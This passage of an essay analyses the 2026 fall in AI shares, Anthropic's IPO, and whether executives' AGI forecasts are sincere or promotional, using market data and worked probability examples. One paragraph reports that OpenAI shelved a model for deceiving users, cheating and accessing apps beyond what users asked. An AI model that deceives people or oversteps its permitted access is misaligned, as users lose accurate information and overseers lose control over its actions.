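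Krugman has used a simpler measure, the total value of a country's shares divided by its yearly GDP. For the United States, the usual version of this ratio peaked at roughly 140% in 2000 and passed 200% in 2025. It is the product of two other ratios:

value of shares ÷ GDP = (profits ÷ GDP) × (value of shares ÷ profits)

If profits are 7% of GDP and shares cost 20 times profits, the stock market is worth 140% of GDP. If profits rise to 10% of GDP and shares cost 21 times profits, it is worth 210%, although investors are paying almost the same price for each dollar of profit. The ratio also includes profits that American companies earn abroad, which are not part of American GDP, and it rises when a large private company goes public. Anthropic's IPO alone added about 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on which shares one counts, without making any existing share more expensive. A high ratio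 does show how much households and pension funds could lose if prices fell.

### Warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF

Central banks mostly worry about those losses and their consequences. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It noted that, by one measure, American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com boom. That measure divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, which smooths out the effect of recessions but makes fast-growing companies look expensive. If a company has averaged $4 a share in profit over ten years and now earns $10, a price of $200 is 50 times the average but only 20 times current profit.

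Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also compared valuations with those of the internet boom that month. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for the boom with debt.

That reassurance soon became outdated. In December 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* quoted UBS credit strategist Matthew Mish as saying that $100 billion of new AI-related debt per quarter "raises eyebrows for anyone that has seen credit cycles". By October 2026, the pace of borrowing had more than doubled.

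Such warnings are little help in predicting when prices will fall. Nvidia's shares cost about $190 when the Bank of England published its warning in October 2025. A year later they cost roughly $240, and in November 2026 they fell as low as $125. An investor who sold at the time of the warning missed the rise but, for at least a few days that November, could have bought the shares back for less.

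Even at the peak, professional investors disagreed about how soon the boom would end. In early October 2026 Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, described AI as a classic bubble close to bursting, while Mike Novogratz of Galaxy Digital thought the mania had not yet peaked, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. On October 13, a week after Nvidia's shares peaked, the investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI had all four excesses he looks for in a bubble: shares cost too much, investors own too many of them, and companies invest and borrow too much. He expected rising bond yields to end the boom by making it harder for AI companies to keep borrowing.

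### The fall from October to December 2026

Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value.

Some of the worst days followed disappointing financial results. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day drop on record, after growth in search advertising slowed. That evening, Amazon reported that its revenue was lower than analysts had expected and that its free cash flow had fallen sharply. Intel's shares fell 29% the next day, also a record, after the company forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq had its worst month in more than a year.

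Google's AI answers were interfering with Alphabet's search advertising. Intel was hurt because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive that fewer people were buying computers. Neither problem came from a lack of demand for AI, and both showed investors that AI could succeed and still reduce the profits of companies they had expected to benefit.

Voters backed limits on data centres in the November midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the first half of the month. On November 20 Nvidia fell 14% and the Nasdaq 5.3%, and Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Huang returned on November 23, and Nvidia rose 30% that day. By November 27 the S&P 500 was heading for its best week in three years, but AI shares fell again on December 4 after the report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets.

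### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic went public in the middle of the market fall. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reported that investors widely treated the listing as a test of confidence in AI. The company sold shares at $83, and they opened on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly made it worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next.

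Anthropic's shares fell below the IPO price on November 24 and hit a low of $73.85 on November 25. They recovered quickly, closing at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and trading at $112.71 on the morning of December 2 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). On December 3 they closed at $121.04, 64% above the low (快科技, *Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026).

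These swings make it hard to infer investors' beliefs about AGI from Anthropic's price. Under the scenario formula, with an ordinary value of $0.6 trillion and an AGI value of $20 trillion, the low on November 25 implies a 3.8% chance that AGI arrives and pays off for shareholders, and the close on December 3 implies 8.2%. No AI news in those six trading days seems important enough to have doubled the probability; the Riemann proof had already come out before the low.

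A shortage of shares is part of the explanation. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering, only 5% to 7% of the company. Investors traded about 2.3 billion shares in the ten trading days to December 3, so each share sold in the offering changed hands more than twice on average. Scheinkman and Xiong's theory of disagreement predicts heavy trading in a small supply of shares during a bubble, but most large IPOs start out this way. A better test of the theory will come when employees and early investors can sell.

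Funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, will also have to buy Anthropic's shares, whatever their managers think of AI. Anthropic joins the index on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Other investors may have bought shares first to sell to these funds.

### Doubts about profits and other causes

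Doubts about AI's profits were spreading well before October. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported in June that the consulting firm Bain had surveyed 951 large companies and found that their savings from AI were well below what they had projected. Most still planned to spend more. Even Sam Altman said the fairest criticism was to ask whether all this spending would pay off in sales.

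Nvidia's fall had other causes too, and its share price gives a rough idea of how much they mattered. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Huang resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for alleged breaches of export controls. Nvidia closed at $173.73 the day before he left and fell as low as $125 while he was away. If the shares were near that low on November 20, their October record was about $240, so they had lost about 27% before he resigned.

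The shares rose 30% on the day Huang returned, recovering about three quarters of what they had lost since he left. This suggests that much of the second half of the fall was due to his absence. But the Riemann proof had come out the weekend before, and some investors may have been responding to that. The shares also lost part of the gain over the next two days.

Rising interest rates are a plausible cause of the fall as a whole, because they reduce the present value of distant profits and make data centres more expensive to finance. But they do not explain the drop in AI shares on December 4. A weak American jobs report lowered the yield on ten-year government bonds from 5.07% to 5.01% that day, which should have helped AI shares. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that with an hour of trading left, the Nasdaq was down 2.4%,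 even though more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen.

Other companies' shares help to separate Nvidia's own troubles from the industry's. If investors had been worried only about Huang and the chips that ended up in China, shares in Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival, should have held up or even gained. At the same hour on December 4, AMD was down 7.8%, Broadcom and Nvidia were each down 8.1%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was down 12%. Tighter export controls could hurt AMD as well, but they would not directly hurt CoreWeave. Doubts about whether customers such as OpenAI will earn enough to pay for the chips would hurt all four companies.

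Profit doubts best explain why the fall was so broad, while the resignation and the inquiries explain why Nvidia did so much worse than the market in November. Nobody can divide the losses precisely among these causes, because they interact. For example, an accounting investigation at Nvidia is more alarming if investors already suspect that its customers cannot afford what they have ordered.

### A repeat of 2000 or a correction

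Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, a Wall Street Journal column of November 22, compared the falls of technology companies that were listed in both booms:

| Company | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from 2026 high to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
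| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. Mackintosh points out that from these figures alone, it would be hard to call one a burst bubble and not the other. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, almost 15% in 2000 and 12% in 2026. In both years, investors moved money into safer industries. The main difference he notes is that the dot-com bust led to a recession, which caused another deep fall in 2001.

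The two years look less alike when measured by the Nasdaq, which had lost about half its value by the end of 2000, compared with 17.9% by November 20, 2026. Mackintosh's list also leaves out the companies that did not survive the dot-com crash and many of the newer companies at the centre of the AI boom. It shows that shares in several large technology companies have crashed, but not that the whole sector has crashed.

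Marcus (2026) had already written in *Game over, man?* on November 16 that the bubble seemed to have popped. He argued that Nvidia had been financing the industry and would probably stop, and that the laboratories still had no technical advantage to protect their profits. Baker called the fall "a good beginning".

In market jargon, a correction is any fall of more than 10% from a recent high, but the word can also mean a temporary setback in a sound market. Those who see the 2026 fall as a correction in the second sense can point to results at Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, and the company raised its forecast for 2027. *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (South, 2026) contrasts these results with the 41% fall in Nvidia's shares in a month. At its low, Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, or roughly 12 times its yearly profit at the latest quarter's rate. Cisco, a common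 comparison, traded at more than 100 times its yearly profit in March 2000. Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% in a quarter, and its shares were at a record by early December.

These figures are good evidence that Nvidia's price in late November depended less on the distant future than Cisco's had. They are weaker evidence that the fall is over. Chip makers' shares often look cheapest just before profits drop, because investors expect the drop. Micron's shares had fallen by half even though, according to Deutscher, the company had already sold 75% of its 2027 output. Greenwood and colleagues also found that rapid sales growth is weak evidence against a crash.

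The recovery in late November doesn't settle the question either. The Nasdaq rose about 35% between late May and mid-July 2000, and investors who took this as the end of the dot-com correction later lost about three quarters of their money.

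## Whether AGI talk is a sales device or a sincere forecast

Critics of the AI industry argue that executives talk about AGI because it brings in money. The executives reply that they believe what they say. Both could be true, since people often sell things they believe in. In either case, AGI could be near or far away.

### The case that AGI claims are promotion

Several critics make versions of the same argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

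1. AGI has no agreed definition, so a claim that it is near cannot fail.
2. Such claims attract investment and favourable government policy.
3. The people who make the claims profit from them.
4. Therefore, the claims work as promotion.

Belsunces Gonçalves's "Deep Hype" paper explains in detail why AGI claims are so hard to test. It collects statements from people such as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and sorts them according to what they leave uncertain. Four of the uncertainties concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Another five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each one gives a promoter another way to change the promise after a disappointment, such as moving the date if AGI is late.

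The paper is theoretical and offers little evidence. It gives no rule for choosing or sorting the statements, so another researcher couldn't repeat the analysis. It also doesn't compare them with statements from people who have nothing to sell. It asserts that predicted dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. That comparison would be hard to interpret because the laboratories raise money so often. If a company is raising money in nine months of the year, about three quarters of its forecasts will coincide with fundraising even if the two are unrelated.

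Some AGI claims are specific enough to turn out wrong. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and he gave the same estimate in 2023, after more than a decade of funding cycles. Critics cannot refute a claim that is too vague to be wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI's promises nearly impossible to verify, but also calls AGI "not technically feasible", which nobody could know without a definition to test.

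In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, described AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could solve any problem seems to justify whatever is done to build it. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about data centre emissions on the grounds that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. It also says the Biden and Trump administrations both used public money and light regulation to help American companies win the race to AGI.

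The evidence that AGI claims bring in investment is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI had little to offer besides such claims when it first raised money, but no study has separated the effect of the term "AGI" from the effects of a laboratory's products, staff and sales.

The third premise is plainly true of executives who own shares, and it makes their statements weaker evidence of what they believe. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive really expects AGI within five years. If 90% of executives who expect it would announce it, and 60% of those who don't would announce it anyway, hearing the announcement should raise the investor's estimate only to 60%:

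0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

If AGI claims attract money, they work as promotion, but this effect doesn't show that the claims are false. A vaccine maker that warns of an epidemic will sell more vaccine, and its warning may still be correct.

### Where the critics disagree

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the idea that these systems are intelligent. In *The AI Con* (2025), they object even to the term "AI". The AI Now Institute cites Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell to support a similar view, that large models can only compress and remix what people have already created.

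The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which may transform the economy over decades. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no single capability will mark this change, because companies need years to reorganise around a new tool. On this view, AGI announcements can mean little even if AI is useful and executives are sincere. Belsunces Gonçalves, by contrast, describes hype as a deliberate strategy and connects it to venture capitalists' hostility to regulation.

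If Bender and Hanna are right, the AGI case in the scenario formula is worth nothing to an investor, and much of the ordinary value is doubtful too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the profits could be large but come late, which would make the AGI case worth much less today.

Recent progress has weakened the first position more. It is hard to describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a remix of existing text, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance. The proof doesn't show how fast hospitals or insurance companies will change how they work, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

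### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe also help sell AI, because customers who hear that a system could end civilisation may conclude that it can handle routine work such as invoices. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. It says that the people most vocal about extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

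Warnings could also help a company by prompting regulation that favors it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) complains that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more.

Critics who see AGI talk as a sales device found an example in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within two weeks, the two companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, gave developers free tools and filed confidential paperwork for their IPOs. Anthropic suggested an international mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." The magazine also found that the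 proposal gave few specifics.

According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed to pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together, with checks that they had done so. According to the report, one company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

The laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two laboratories each get 8 points if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 10. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer an enforceable agreement to slow down. A frightened laboratory would therefore keep racing and ask for an agreement, but so would a cynical one that wanted to look responsible and expected no agreement, so the events of June are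 consistent with either motive.

The same ambiguity applies to the petition that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asking the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of AI development. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the companies of seeking favourable regulation, or of asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. A slowdown could reduce the value of shares that many of the signatories own, but it could also protect their employers from new competitors.

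Warnings about AI can harm the companies that issue them, which counts against the theory that they are advertising. Few industries try to attract customers by saying that their product might kill everyone, and frightened voters can demand restrictions, as they did over data centres in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mills called extreme, are poor evidence for either side because the law requires a company to disclose its risks.

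The theory that AGI talk is a sales device can also become as hard to refute as the claims its supporters criticise. If they count both promises of abundance and predictions of disaster as advertising, they need to specify what an honest executive who was worried about AI would say instead.

### Beliefs from before the money

Many people expected machines to surpass humans long before anyone could make money from the prediction. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic.

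This makes it unlikely that the executives invented their beliefs for investors, but it is weaker support for the dates they now predict for AGI. Amodei's 2016 work was about accidents with AI systems in general, and someone can worry about those without expecting AGI within a few years.

Sincere founders can also give a misleading picture as a group, because investors choose which of them to fund. Suppose 1,000 researchers honestly estimate when AGI will arrive, and their answers are spread evenly between 5 and 55 years from now. If investors back the 20 with the shortest estimates, every funded founder will expect AGI within about six years, although the average researcher expects it in 30. The public will then hear mostly from people with unusually short estimates.

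Researchers who don't work for AI companies are therefore a useful check, but they disagree. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association published the survey in March 2025, before the advances of 2026, and the question was about scaling up current methods, not whether AGI is possible.

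Forecasters at the non-profit AI Futures Project have reached the opposite conclusion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of the same forecasters published in 2025 and that many readers thought far too fast. The forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

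When one of these forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is hard to explain if he was only promoting OpenAI.

Fast progress makes the executives' forecasts more credible, but it isn't evidence that the executives were sincere, because someone who predicted AGI purely to raise money could turn out to be right.

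### How much caution has cost

Expensive actions can be better evidence of sincerity than statements. In the earlier example, suppose the chief executive also delays an important product because of safety concerns. If 30% of executives who were worried would do this, but only 5% of those who weren't, an investor who thought there was a 50% chance that the executive was worried should raise that to 86%. If the delay costs so little that 25% of the executives who weren't worried would also do it, the figure is only 55%. The strength of the evidence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions therefore depends on how much the companies gave up.

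OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the decision doesn't look like a publicity stunt.

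GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but OpenAI had plenty of other new products when it cancelled the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's sales by 10% for six weeks (an invented figure), shelving it cost about $0.6 billion in sales, or 0.05% of the company's $1.25 trillion valuation. A purely commercial company might have done the same, since customers don't want software that deceives them.

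Anthropic's delay was more clearly voluntary. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to areas such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

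Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the AI Futures Project's model, so the result is not independent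 confirmation.

These estimates measure progress in AI, not money. If the new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue. Anthropic may recover some of this, because it has been short of computing power and can use the capacity it frees up to serve paying customers. The cost could be much higher if the delay makes Anthropic less likely to win the race to AGI. In the $20 trillion example, lowering its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would cost shareholders about $19 billion.

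The delay is weak evidence of what Amodei believes about AGI. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal works best when it is harder for impostors to send than for honest people. But an executive who secretly thinks AGI is decades away would expect to lose little by waiting six weeks, while one who thinks it is imminent would risk letting a competitor build it first. The delay is better evidence of concern about safety, because only someone who takes the danger seriously would expect to gain much from waiting.

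It isn't certain that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was genuine. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's newsletter. They had been recovering from a low the previous week, so the announcement may not have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't regard it as a disaster.

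Caution also benefits Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders would need to know both what it gave up and what it gained in staff and customers to judge that claim.

In September, Altman called for slower development and said that an IPO would be "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. OpenAI gave up raising money from public investors for a time, but then turned to private ones. It was also losing billions of dollars a quarter, which is an ordinary reason to postpone a listing.

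Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. This reading is reasonable, because both companies have so far accepted short delays but neither has given up its competitive position. Amodei answers that stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian governments. If he is right, continuing to compete is consistent with his fears, although he would also do so without them.

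### Motive, sincerity, accuracy and price

Arguments about AGI talk often go wrong because they use evidence about one question to answer another:

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Why did the executive say it? (motive) | The audience, the timing and earlier drafts |
| Does the executive believe it? (sincerity) | Private forecasts and costly actions |
| Is it likely to be true? (accuracy) | Tests of AI systems and the record of past forecasts |
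| Did investors pay more because of it? (effect on price) | Price changes when a statement contains new information |

An executive who predicts AGI by 2030 only because a funding round is about to close might still believe the prediction. It might also come true, even if investors ignore it because they have heard it before. In the telecoms boom, executives' claim about the growth of internet traffic was wrong and expensive, whether or not the people who repeated it believed it.

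Critics who show that AGI talk attracts money have not shown that AGI is far away. A laboratory's shares can also be overpriced even if it proves a famous theorem.

### What would help to settle it

Private documents are the most direct evidence of sincerity. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its early emails public. In one from September 2017, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed company structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. This suggests that OpenAI's founders took AGI seriously in private, though Musk was also their most important donor. Emails from 2017 don't show when the same people now expect AGI to arrive. To find out, someone would have to compare a laboratory's public forecasts with those it uses to plan its budgets. If the public forecasts were regularly more optimistic, and the gap widened before funding rounds, critics who call AGI talk a sales device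 would have a strong case.

Share sales are easier to observe, because directors and senior executives of listed American companies, which now include Anthropic, must generally report their trades within two business days. An executive who predicted AGI within three years and sold nearly all their shares at the first opportunity would look insincere. Selling some shares would mean little, because even a believer should not keep a whole fortune in one company.

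To tell whether a laboratory has really slowed down, outsiders need to know how it uses its computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% to make AI more capable and 4% for other research, such as safety. They roughly estimate that if every company limited the first figure to 15% from January 2027, an explosive acceleration in AI progress would be delayed by a year. Such a limit would be a far greater sacrifice for a laboratory than a six-week delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down in an interview with Fortune (2026).

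Accuracy requires forecasts with a date, a probability and a clear test. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the average of (forecast – outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast whether AI will reach each of five milestones by the end of a year, and it reaches two:

| Forecaster | Probability given to each milestone | Brier score |
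|---|---|---|
| Optimistic executive | 80% | 0.40 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Sceptical professor | 20% | 0.28 |

The executive does worst here, but the result would reverse if AI reached four of the five milestones. Milestones from a single year also tend to depend on the same breakthroughs, so a fair comparison needs forecasts from many years.

Few executives make forecasts that anyone could score this way. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which gives a time frame but no probability. Legg's forecast for 2028 has both, but a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not it comes true.
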